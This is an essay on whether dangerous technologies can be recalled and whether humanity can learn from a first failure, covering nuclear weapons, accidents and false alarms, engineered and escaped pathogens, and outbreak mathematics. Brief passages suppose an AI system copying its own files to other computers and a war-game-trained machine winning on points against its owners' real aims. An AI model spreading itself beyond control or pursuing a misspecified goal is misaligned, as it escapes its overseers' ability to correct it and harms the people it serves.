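# Can It Be Recalled, and Can We Learn from the First Failure? Two Tests of a Dangerous Technology, Applied to Nuclear Weapons, Pathogens and Advanced AI

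## What the two tests ask and where they come from

When people judge how dangerous a technology is, they often ask two questions. Could anyone recall it once it is loose? If it failed, would people survive and be able to work out what went wrong and try again? Since about 1960, scientists and philosophers have asked these questions about nuclear weapons, organisms altered in a laboratory and artificial intelligence (AI), usually to argue that the technology was unlike ordinary machines, which engineers build, break and mend. Some writers on AI now say that humanity will face a "first critical try", an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt.

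Suppose a carmaker finds that the brakes on one model fail in the cold. It knows which cars have the part, it can write to most of the owners, and a garage can fit a new one in an afternoon. Some drivers will have crashed before the letter arrives, but the engineers can take the failed brakes apart and design better ones for the next model. Now suppose that a laboratory releases a new bacterium that thrives in soil. Nobody has a record of where it went or a way to recall it, and it multiplies while the laboratory is still deciding how to respond.

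### Taking a thing back

Recall means finding, reaching and removing a released thing before it does its harm or outgrows the effort to remove it. The recall fails if any of these steps fails.

To find something that has been released, people have to know that it is out, which can be hard, and where every copy is. Car makers can use registration records to trace their cars, but a family that wants an embarrassing video off the internet has no such list, and the video can spread again from one forgotten copy on a phone. Even when people know where something is, they may be unable to retrieve it. Operators can track a dead satellite for years without any way to bring it down.

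The last condition is that a recall must remove things faster than they multiply. Cars meet it easily, because the number of faulty cars does not grow during the recall. Something that copies itself may not. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, the number doubles every day, and a crew can destroy 800 a day. After the first day 1,200 are left, then 1,600, then 2,400. A crew that could destroy 1,100 a day would finish on the fourth day. But starting three days later would make the recall impossible for this crew, because it would face 8,000 copies and would need to destroy more than 8,000 a day to reduce the number.

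Some things never spread but still act before anyone can stop them. A bullet, for example, does not multiply, and everyone may know exactly where it is going.

### Learning from its failure

Learning from a failure requires that someone survives it, that its cause can be found, that the finding applies to the next attempt, and that there is time to act on it. Air travel usually meets all four conditions. After a crash, people are left to investigate, and the wreckage and flight recordings let them find the cause. Their findings apply to other aircraft of the same type that are still flying, and airlines can ground those aircraft while mechanics replace the faulty part.

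Each of these is of little use without the others. A fire may destroy the evidence of its cause. A general who has studied the last war thoroughly may face a weapon that did not exist then. A town may learn from a flood that its dike is a metre too low, but flood again a week later, before it can raise the dike.

Whether a failure is survivable also depends on who is supposed to learn from it. A parachutist whose only parachute fails to open learns nothing she can use, but its manufacturer may learn a good deal. Most accidents leave someone else able to learn from them, and most safety engineering depends on this. A failure is irreversible for a person or group if they can neither restore the earlier state nor try again.

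### Why one test cannot stand in for the other

The result of one test does not determine the result of the other, but the two are easy to confuse because the most frightening cases fail both.

| | Failure leaves room to learn | Failure leaves no room to learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can recall it** | A car with faulty brakes. The maker mends the cars on the road and changes the next model. | A restaurant dish that makes guests ill. The cook takes it off the menu, but the leftovers have gone out with the rubbish and nobody ever finds out which ingredient did it. |
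| **Nobody can recall it** | An angry message to the wrong person. The sender cannot make anyone unread it, but checks the address from then on. | A jump with a single parachute. Nobody can call the jumper back to the plane, and if the canopy stays shut she makes no second jump. |

Each cell describes a technology together with the arrangements around it, which people can change. If the restaurant froze a sample of every dish, its cook could find the bad ingredient. A reserve parachute would let the jumper survive a failure and learn from it.

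Neither test measures how much harm is at stake, so we also need to consider scale, meaning how many people a failure reaches and how badly it hurts them. A garden flower that spreads across a whole county can't be recalled, but it does little harm. A bad medicine may kill thousands of people before its maker removes it from every pharmacy, even though every box is within reach. Scale is mostly separate from the two tests, but it affects the learning test when a failure is so large that no one is left unharmed to learn from it.

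### Failures too large or too fast to teach anything

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised both questions about computers when they could play checkers well and chess passably. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes checkers programs that adjusted their play using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener warned that people might understand what a machine had done only long after it had finished, when criticism would be of no use.

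Wiener explained the danger with a comparison from medicine. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but falls over, much as a paralysed man would, because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch and "not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. This adds a step to recall that the car maker never has to think about. Someone has to notice that a thing needs recalling before anyone can find or reach it, and a fast machine leaves little time to do so.

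Wiener's other example was a learning machine in charge of the button in a nuclear war. He wrote that nobody could train it on real wars, because enough of them to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity first. Even if people survived, the weapons would have changed so much that the old experience would no longer apply. These are separate failures of the learning test, the first of survival and the second of carrying a lesson over to the next attempt. The machine would have to be trained on war games instead, and Wiener warned that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points while losing everything the country cared about.

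Wolf Häfele reached a similar conclusion, although he designed reactors, wanted more of them built, and thought many of his opponents' statements wrong and even harmful. In *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, published in *Minerva* in July 1974, Häfele (1973) granted that the public had real grounds for unease about nuclear power. Engineers can add safety devices until the chance of an accident is below any small number they choose, but they cannot reduce it to zero. Newton's law covers every falling apple, but predicting how one particular apple will fall requires measuring where it hangs and how it is moving. A power plant has too many such details for anyone to measure them all.

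Engineers have always dealt with that remainder by trial and error, improving their designs after failures. Häfele argued that reactor engineers could no longer rely on this method because the errors would do too much damage. "Every country is too small for that", he wrote, and eventually the globe would be too. Learning from accidents could also take too long. He discussed failure rates between one in a thousand and one in ten million a year. At one in a million, a country with a hundred plants would wait ten thousand years, on average, for an accident that might show whether the figure was right.

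Reactor engineers partly got around this problem by testing the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps separately. But to predict how the whole plant would behave, they had to assume how the parts would affect one another, and the more parts they combined, the more they relied on details nobody had measured. They could also test the whole plant at once, but that would show that one plant worked on one day and little more. Häfele called the extreme case of such a test a "happening". He used the term "hypotheticality" for the region beyond the reach of such tests, where arguments cannot be settled because nobody is allowed to run the experiment that would settle them.

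Häfele proposed formal debate in place of the experiment. Licensing hearings forced designers to answer their opponents' arguments under a deadline, and arms talks had at least led the United States and the Soviet Union to understand each other's reasoning. Debate is a weak substitute, because exposing a bad argument in a hearing does not supply the missing record of accidents.

Häfele thought reactors were only the first of a wider class. Another example was solar collectors covering areas many times the size of West Germany, which might shift rainfall in ways nobody could test beforehand. He also included nuclear war, because armies had always learned how to use a new weapon by using it and could not do so with this one. The reactor case is weaker than the war case. Häfele moved from calling trial and error "not acceptable" for reactors to calling it impossible, which is a different claim.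 People could still learn from a reactor accident, even an unacceptable one, whereas a full nuclear war might leave nobody to study it.

### Releases that nobody can undo

The plainest statement of the recall test came from biology. In the 1970s researchers learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Their favourite host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia University, attacked the work in a 1976 letter to the journal *Science*, which he later reprinted in *The Sun and the Death*, a part of his memoirs. He wrote that people can stop splitting the atom, visiting the moon or using aerosols, "But you cannot recall a new form of life." A bacterium carrying foreign genes, he argued, would outlive the person who made it and that person's grandchildren.

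Chargaff's comparison depends on the difference between stopping an activity and recovering what it has already released. His own list does not fit this distinction neatly, because a country that stops splitting atoms still has its nuclear waste, which he himself called an unresolved and fearful problem. But waste does not multiply, so the store stops growing once the reactors close, whereas the bacterium would go on, as he put it, multiplying to the end of time. According to Migneco (2015), Chargaff saw the two sciences as a pair, which had each mistreated a nucleus and crossed a line that people should have shrunk from.

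Defenders of the research answered that it would use weakened strains that could not live in the gut. Chargaff replied that bacteria exchange genes there, so a strain's new genes could survive in other bacteria after it died. The worst of it, he wrote, was that "we shall never know" what caused any damage, since so little was understood about how bacteria and viruses act on higher forms of life. On his account, the research would also fail the learning test, because nobody could trace a failure to its cause. If an organism cannot be recalled, safety depends on containment (keeping it from spreading beyond a bounded place), and Chargaff's remedies all came before any release. He wanted a ban on hosts that live in humans, a federal monopoly on genetic engineering, and eventually all the research in one place, such as Fort Detrick.

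Chargaff's letter showed that a mistake would be permanent but gave no argument about its scale. He mostly took it for granted that a permanent mistake would be a grave one. Time's *Doomsday* contrasted him with the Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis, who was so sure the technique was safe that he publicly offered to try it on himself. Even the scientists who had asked for a pause in some of these experiments had no evidence that the experiments were hazardous. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since something can be both harmless and impossible to recall.

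Bill Joy, a computer scientist, extended the worry about copying, and with it the recall test, from bacteria to machines. His April 2000 article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" discussed robots and microscopic devices that might one day build more of themselves, so that a single mistake could grow without anyone repeating it. These machines were still hypothetical, whereas Chargaff's bacteria were already dividing in every laboratory that kept them. A reply in *The Invisible Future* noted how often Joy invoked J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had warned of the dangers of the nuclear age, and cautioned against dismissing people who give such warnings as enemies of progress.

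David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more mundane and much more common obstacle. He argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can avoid the harm a technology does only if they know about the harm and can still change the technology. These two conditions are seldom met at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

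A technology can become hard to recall without spreading fast or copying itself. A city knows where all its motorways are and could dig them up, but people have bought houses and taken jobs that depend on those roads, and each year more people do. Collingridge contributed the idea that recall is a matter of degree and gets harder as a technology becomes established. He also linked the two tests, which are independent in principle. In practice, it takes years of use to learn what a technology does, and that use makes it hard to take back.

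### When the whole species would have to do the learning

When a factory owner goes bankrupt, other factory owners can learn from his failure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what happens when a disaster leaves no others to learn from it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) considered nuclear holocaust alongside the prospect of machine intelligence and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Bostrom (2009) defined an existential disaster as one that would either end the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become.

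According to *Existential Risks*, people formed their attitudes to danger by trial and error in coping with disasters such as plagues, which struck many times. The plagues were terrible, but none decided the long-term fate of the species. Before the middle of the twentieth century, the paper says, there were probably no significant dangers on that scale except an asteroid or comet impact, and certainly none that anyone could do anything about. People's habits in dealing with risk therefore come entirely from disasters that left survivors. Announcing the paper in Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom claimed that existential risks share features that make ordinary risk management unworkable.

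Bostrom made humanity as a whole the learner in the second test, which left no bystander. Part of his conclusion follows from the definition alone, because nobody can learn if everyone is dead. This is compatible with the view of the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who defended trial and error as the safer way to handle most risks. The definition does not establish that any particular technology belongs in the class. For that, someone has to show that the technology could fail on such a scale, and that no smaller failure would come first and teach people enough to prevent it.

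## Nuclear weapons: no recall after launch, but failures that left room to learn

We can apply both tests to about eighty years of experience with nuclear weapons. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. But most people survived the failures that have occurred, and could often work out what had gone wrong. These failures include a test explosion that was larger than expected, several bomber crashes and a series of false warnings. The exception would be the full-scale war that Wiener and Häfele had in mind, which has never happened.

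### Why a bomber can turn back and a missile cannot

From the late 1950s, American bombers on alert could take off on a mere suspicion of attack, because taking off did not commit anyone to war. The crews would fly to a turning point outside Soviet territory and go home unless they received a coded order to continue, so they would also turn back if their radios failed. Their targets were many hours away, which left time to check the warning.

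A missile cannot be recalled after launch, even if the radio works. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive in half that time or less. The rocket motors burn for only the first few minutes, and the warhead then coasts through space towards its target.

American safeguards therefore come before the launch. One is the permissive action link, which War on the Rocks describes as keeping a warhead from arming until someone enters the correct code. The Air Force also requires many overlapping checks on its nuclear software, which make it far easier to block a launch than to start one, according to the Arms Control Association. Once a missile is flying, the only way left to stop it is to shoot it down. *Defending the United States* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2022) called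 the American interceptor system "limited and unproven" more than twenty years after its development. Its operators had not shown that it could handle decoys and other countermeasures that cost very little compared with the missile.

### A proposal to destroy missiles in flight

The American military already had a way to stop its own missiles in flight. It fitted missiles on test flights with explosives that a safety officer could set off by remote control if the missile strayed, but it left the explosives off armed missiles. The journalist Eric Schlosser, in a passage reprinted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, wrote that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, feared that the Soviets might find a way to blow up every missile in midflight. General Thomas Power, who had led the command, thought the mere existence of such a device would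 give enemy agents a chance to turn the weapons into duds.

Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought engineers could overcome this problem. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), he proposed a system in which sensors at the silo and satellites overhead would report every launch to a control centre. The people with authority to launch would decide whether the launch was legitimate. If it wasn't, satellites would relay a destruct code to the warhead, and the government would tell the threatened country where to look. He calculated that a 12-watt satellite transmitter would be strong enough.

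Proving that the warhead was gone was harder. Disarming it by radio would be cheapest, but the country in its path could not tell that this had worked and might fire back. If a conventional explosive destroyed the warhead instead, that country might suspect that the explosion was staged. Frankel therefore considered detonating the warhead far out in space, at a very low yield, so that the country's satellites could detect the X-rays.

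Frankel's answer to the fear of sabotage was a random code 32 binary digits long. There are about 4.3 billion such codes. If the missile allowed a hundred attempts and rejected all further ones, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of guessing the code. A spy could still steal it, so Frankel added a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism once the president had irrevocably decided on war.

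Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they disliked the extra complexity and the risk that it would make their missiles less reliable. He also considered whether a president might launch missiles as a bluff, intending to destroy them later, and thought the history of the previous forty years made this unlikely. But he expected the system to give leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether a reported attack was real, and to make a threat to launch on warning more believable. This effect on launch decisions seems a better reason to doubt the system than the risk of sabotage. A leader who thinks he can cancel a launch may order one sooner, and the other side, watching the missiles on radar, has no reason to trust that he will cancel it.

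The United States and the Soviet Union had promised something close to this in 1971. Their agreement on nuclear accidents committed each country to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any of its weapons involved in an accident. Frankel searched archives and asked former senior officials but found no official study of how to do this to a missile in flight. Nothing public suggests that the United States has installed such a system since.

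### Warheads that people can count

Nuclear weapons seem much easier to recall before launch. A warhead does not copy itself, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list as a difference from AI. Building one takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which come from large and expensive plants. International inspectors keep accounts of both materials and treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

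Governments have dismantled nuclear weapons they had already built. South Africa built six bombs in secret and dismantled them all before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. The world's arsenals fell from more than 70,000 warheads at their peak in the 1980s to about 12,500 more recently, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review.

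The knowledge of how to build a bomb cannot be recalled, and a few lost bombs still lie on the seabed. But building one also requires the material, and a person has to decide to fire it. The Modern War Institute sees nuclear security as essentially a matter of controlling people through chains of command, locks and treaties.

### The test that had to be right on paper

Before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, physicists had to consider a failure that would allow no second try. Edward Teller had worried that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released would heat the next layer of air, and the reaction might spread around the world. No laboratory could produce such temperatures, so the physicists had to settle the question by calculation.

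Teller took the worry to colleagues including Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, whose later interview is introduced in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they had ruled it out by the time Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it at the test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in Los Alamos report LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after Trinity, so the report may not follow the earlier reasoning exactly.

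The fire can spread only if each newly heated layer of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei and radiate it away through the transparent air. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic version, any two nitrogen nuclei that met would react, and every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any of the likely reactions could release.

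Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at around a hundred billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature, and in a larger fireball the electrons would lose still more energy by colliding with light. The report could not, however, exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and it called for more work because the experimental basis was poor.

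James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought at Trinity that the atmosphere had caught fire, because the flash was much bigger and longer than he expected. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that the oceans could burn only if they contained about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do, and if a bomb of 20 million megatons set them off. The largest bomb ever tested released about 50 megatons, the energy of 50 million tons of TNT.

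### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The explosion left a crater a mile wide.

The usual explanation for the excess yield, which *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) calls "oft reported", concerns the lithium in the fuel. About 40 per cent was lithium-6, which the designers knew would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. Most of the rest was lithium-7, and The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon* attributes the excess yield to neutrons that turned this into tritium too. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers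 did not realise how much the fuel as a whole would add to the yield. The National Security Archive noted in 2014 that the government still kept the cause of the miscalculation secret.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), compared this mistake with the ignition check. Both calculations originated with the same group of physicists in the summer of 1942, who got one right and the other wrong. The comparison is a little unfair to LA-602, which made many assumptions that overstated the danger. But exaggerating a known reaction gives little protection against one that nobody has considered, and on the usual account an overlooked reaction made Bravo so large.

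The bomb exploded on a coral reef and threw up huge amounts of radioactive debris. The debris fell on Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, where people became gravely ill. American forces evacuated 236 islanders, but only after two days. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, which was 14 miles outside the official danger area and had received no warning. One of the men died that September. The US government learned that its secret had been exposed when the boat returned to port.

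Officials blamed the nearby fallout on a shift in the wind, but a 2013 government study traced it to the nature of the explosion. This matters for the learning test because people who misidentify the cause of a failure will correct the wrong thing. Other lessons came sooner, including one about the danger area, which the Navy had drawn to keep spies out rather than to protect anyone's health. After the boat's return, the Navy enlarged it tenfold, to 570,000 square miles.

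Stopping the tests took much longer. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a standstill, and Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to end testing near their homes. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a pause because they thought the Soviet Union would cheat and catch up. The National Security Archive credits the outcry with helping to start the movement that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty came nine years after Bravo and two years after the Soviet Union tested its 50-megaton bomb.

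### Crashed bombers

Bombers on airborne alert had to fly constantly, and some crashed. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs of nearly 4 megatons each. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps that would arm it in an attack. A safety engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

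Five years later another B-52 collided with its refuelling plane over Palomares, in Spain. Three of the bomber's four bombs fell on land, and the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. The Navy took about eighty days to recover the fourth from the sea. In January 1968 a fire brought down a third B-52 near the American air base at Thule, in Greenland, and the explosives in its bombs spread plutonium across the sea ice.

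The Air Force reduced its armed patrols after Palomares and ended them within days of Thule. In 1968 the Pentagon required that new weapons have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in any such accident. Engineers then designed a switch that closes only on a signal too specific for a fire or crash to produce by chance, and paired it with parts that fail early in a fire and disable the bomb. They also developed explosives that are much harder to set off by impact.

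These were good corrections, but the first bombs with the new safety system entered service only in 1977, and older ones stayed in use without it. In 1990, 22 years after Thule, the government was still taking an older type of missile off alert bombers because of doubts about its safety.

### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile strike. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. Someone had fed data for a simulated attack into the live system. NORAD afterwards built a separate centre for tests.

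In June 1980 the screens showed missiles again, in numbers that kept changing and made no sense. NORAD left the equipment as it was in the hope that the fault would recur, and three days later it did. Engineers traced it to a failing computer chip worth less than a dollar. The chip had corrupted routine test messages, which had the same format as real warnings but with the number of missiles set to zero. The engineers then changed the test messages and added error checks.

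The Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system indicated the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that a real attack would not begin with five missiles and reported a malfunction. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Each failure was survivable because someone could check the warning against other evidence or had reason to doubt it. If anyone had fired missiles in response, the error would have been discovered too late to stop them.

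### How well the military learned

The political scientist Scott Sagan used this record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to test two theories about organisations that handle dangerous technology. One held that careful design, backup systems and constant training can make such organisations extremely reliable. The other held that in complicated systems, small faults will sooner or later combine in ways nobody foresaw. The nuclear forces should have supported the first theory, because they had money, discipline and every reason to be careful.

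Sagan found far more close calls than the public knew about, and found that they tended to recur. On 28 October 1962, as the Cuban missile crisis was ending, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. An operator had been running a test tape when a satellite happened to come over the horizon. Seventeen years later, NORAD again mistook simulated data for real data. Sagan also noticed that the bomber at Thule was there partly to watch over the base's warning radar. If one of its bombs had exploded and destroyed the radar, commanders in the United States might have mistaken the accident for the start of an attack.

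He explained the poor learning by how the organisations worked. Officers who reported a mistake risked blame, and secrecy kept one unit's mistakes from the others. Commanders could also take a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked, since nothing had exploded. These problems affect the second condition of the learning test, finding the cause. The evidence had often survived, but the people who held it had reasons not to examine it closely or share it.

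Yet no accident with a nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon counted 32 serious accidents with American weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a nuclear explosion, the chance of no explosion in all 32 would be slightly better than even. At 9 per cent, it would still be about one in twenty. The record therefore rules out a very high risk per accident, but we can't tell from it whether good engineering or fairly good luck prevented an explosion. The actual risk also varied between accidents, since some of the earliest bombs had no nuclear core installed when they crashed.

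Sagan's evidence is compatible with the clean record. The military learned slowly and unevenly, but it had decades because each failure was small enough to let it keep learning.

### Chernobyl

Häfele had argued that errors with reactors would do too much damage for engineers to learn from them. On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test and spread radioactive material across Europe. Some thirty people died within months, and the authorities eventually moved about 350,000 people from their homes. Nobody could collect the fallout. But most of the world was unharmed, and the Soviet Union had more than a dozen reactors of the same type to correct.

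In 1986 an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, relying on Soviet accounts, blamed the Chernobyl accident mostly on the operators. In 1992 it revised this and gave much more weight to the reactor's design. In this type of reactor, the nuclear reaction sped up when the cooling water boiled. The control rods also had graphite tips, which at first increased the power in the lower part of the reactor when the operators pushed the rods in to shut it down.

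Engineers had a smaller warning in 1983, when they saw the effect of the rods during tests at a plant in Lithuania. The designers discussed restricting how the rods were used but did not do it. They fixed the design only after the explosion. They rebuilt the rods, changed the fuel so that boiling had less effect, and made the shutdown faster. Chernobyl's last reactor ran until 2000.

### What a full-scale war would leave

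A large nuclear war would have no such outside observers if its effects reached every country. This could happen mainly through smoke from burning cities. Soot could rise above the weather, where no rain would wash it out, and block sunlight for years, ruining harvests far from the fighting. Researchers called this "nuclear winter" in the 1980s.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested, reviewed existing evidence without new modelling and excluded radioactive fallout. The committee described four possible wars, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and traced the effects from explosion to fire, smoke, climate, crops and society. Uncertainty accumulates at each step. Climate models are fairly good, but nobody has a good understanding of how a modern city would burn or how people would behave afterwards. The committee concluded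 that these gaps prevent precise predictions for any given war.

Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that studies largely agree that a great deal of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the whole Earth, but disagree about how much would get there. University researchers mostly expect severe cooling, while scientists at the American weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross suspects the laboratories of protecting their own interests, but grants that criticism of the university work can be sound. Scientists' affiliations cannot settle how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

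The estimates of deaths differ accordingly. *Extinction of the human species* cites Xia and colleagues, who estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. It also cites Reisner and colleagues, who predicted less soot and milder effects. The review considers a nuclear war unlikely to cause human extinction directly.

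Even on the worst of these figures, therefore, some people would probably survive to learn from the war. They would already know that nuclear war is ruinous, but the details of what went wrong would be harder to establish. If the war began with a false alarm, for example, the evidence might be destroyed along with the command centres. In the National Academies' scenarios, each country fires only half its weapons and keeps the rest in reserve, so there could also be a second nuclear war.

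The National Academies warned that the cooling would come suddenly, leaving people and other living things little opportunity to adapt. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production* examines in advance how New Zealand could feed itself if a distant war cut off all its trade, in scenarios ranging from no nuclear winter to heavy soot. A country that waited until its first failed harvest to decide which crops to plant would already have lost a year's food.

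## Pathogens and other things that copy themselves

Governments could dismantle most of the world's warheads because no warhead makes another. A virus may leave a laboratory in one person and reach a thousand before anyone knows it has escaped. Yet many escaped viruses die out on their own, and health workers have eradicated one human disease, smallpox. Part of the difference between these outcomes is due to chance, which we can calculate.

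### How likely one escape is to die out

The outcome depends mainly on the reproduction number (R), the average number of new cases that one case produces. If R stays below 1, each round of infection is smaller on average than the last, and the outbreak ends. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing, but it may still end by chance if the first few people infected don't pass it on.

Mathematicians treat the outbreak as a branching process, a family tree in which every case has a random number of children. Let q be the chance that the tree growing from one case eventually dies out. This happens if the first case infects nobody. It also happens if the first case infects one person whose own tree dies out, which has chance q, or two people whose trees both die out, which has chance q × q, and so on. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of infecting nobody, one person and two people, then q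 = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + … When the number of new cases follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent events with a fixed average, this sum simplifies to:

q = exp(R(q − 1))

The value q = 1 always solves this equation. At R = 0.8 there is no smaller solution, so the outbreak is certain to die out, after five cases on average. When R is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the actual chance that the outbreak dies out. That chance is about 42 per cent at R = 1.5 and about 6 per cent at R = 3.

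Suppose the virus escapes ten separate times at R = 1.5. The chance that all ten outbreaks die out is 0.42^10, or about one in 6,000. The chance is the same for a single outbreak that has grown to ten current cases, so luck is unlikely to end an outbreak except at the very beginning.

The Poisson pattern assumes that everyone is about equally likely to infect others, which is often wrong. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005) noted that an average can hide large differences between people, as with SARS, when a few patients infected unusually many others. For COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* fitted a model to the number of cases in each country and suggested that about 10 per cent of infected people may have caused 80 per cent of the spread.

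Epidemiologists describe this unevenness with a number k, which is small when a few people cause most of the infections. The equation becomes q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k). The estimate of k for COVID-19 was about 0.1, and the table uses that value to show the chance that every introduction dies out.

| R | One introduction, even spread | Ten introductions, even spread | One introduction, superspreading | Ten introductions, superspreading |
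|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 0.02% | 93% | 50% |
| 3 | 6% | practically 0% | 84% | 17% |

With superspreading, most infected people infect nobody, so most escapes from a laboratory die out. The few that survive tend to grow explosively, because they usually include someone who infected many people. A laboratory that has had several harmless leaks may therefore have learned very little about the next one. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, similarly distinguish outbreaks that fade by chance from those that people bring under control.

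Once an outbreak is too large to die out by chance, recalling it means pushing R, the average number of people each case infects, below 1 and holding it there. Health workers usually do this by keeping the virus from reaching new hosts rather than by destroying it directly, and the work is slow even when it succeeds. If 1,000 people are infectious and R drops to 0.8, they will still lead to about 4,000 more infections. It would take about 31 rounds of infection, or seven months at a week per round, for the expected number of new cases per round to fall below one. The arithmetic is the same for weeds, rabbits or an AI system that copies its own files to other computers, although R may be much harder to measure.

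Copying also introduces errors, which can make a virus better at spreading while people are still trying to stop it, whereas a faulty brake doesn't change during a recall. In Britain, the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus spread more easily than earlier variants, causing a surge of cases that led the government to tighten restrictions.

### SARS and smallpox

SARS, a coronavirus disease that often led to severe pneumonia, appeared in southern China in November 2002. In February 2003 a sick doctor stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong and infected more than a dozen guests and visitors, some of whom carried the virus to Canada, Vietnam and Singapore. By July, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the outbreak contained, about 8,100 people in some thirty countries and territories had fallen ill and nearly 800 had died.

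There was no vaccine or proven drug. Hospitals isolated patients and protected their staff, while health workers traced and quarantined the people each patient had met. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) examines when such simple measures are likely to work. Besides R, the key number is the share of infections that come from people without symptoms.

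Suppose each case would infect three others on average (R = 3), and doctors isolate every patient as soon as symptoms appear. If a tenth of infections come from people without symptoms, R falls to 0.3 and the outbreak ends. If half do, R is still 1.5 and the outbreak keeps growing. Most SARS patients infected others only once they were visibly ill. The COVID-19 virus often spread from people who felt well, which Thompson and colleagues consider a key reason it still circulates.

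Smallpox took much longer. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but WHO's member states did not resolve to eradicate the disease until 1959, and the campaign made slow progress until WHO expanded it in 1967. The last person to catch it naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

The smallpox virus lived only in people, so it could not return from an animal. It gave nearly everyone it infected a rash that a villager could recognise from a picture, and one vaccination protected people for years. If each case would otherwise infect five people, more than four in five must be immune to bring R, the average number of people each case infects, below 1. That level of immunity was hard to reach in crowded or remote places. Vaccinators instead found each case and vaccinated the people nearby, so that the virus had no one left to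 infect in that area.

But the virus was still in laboratory freezers. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. Her mother caught a mild case from her and recovered, and health workers vaccinated and quarantined several hundred other people. Parker died in September. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably reached her through a duct, but a court was not persuaded and cleared the university.

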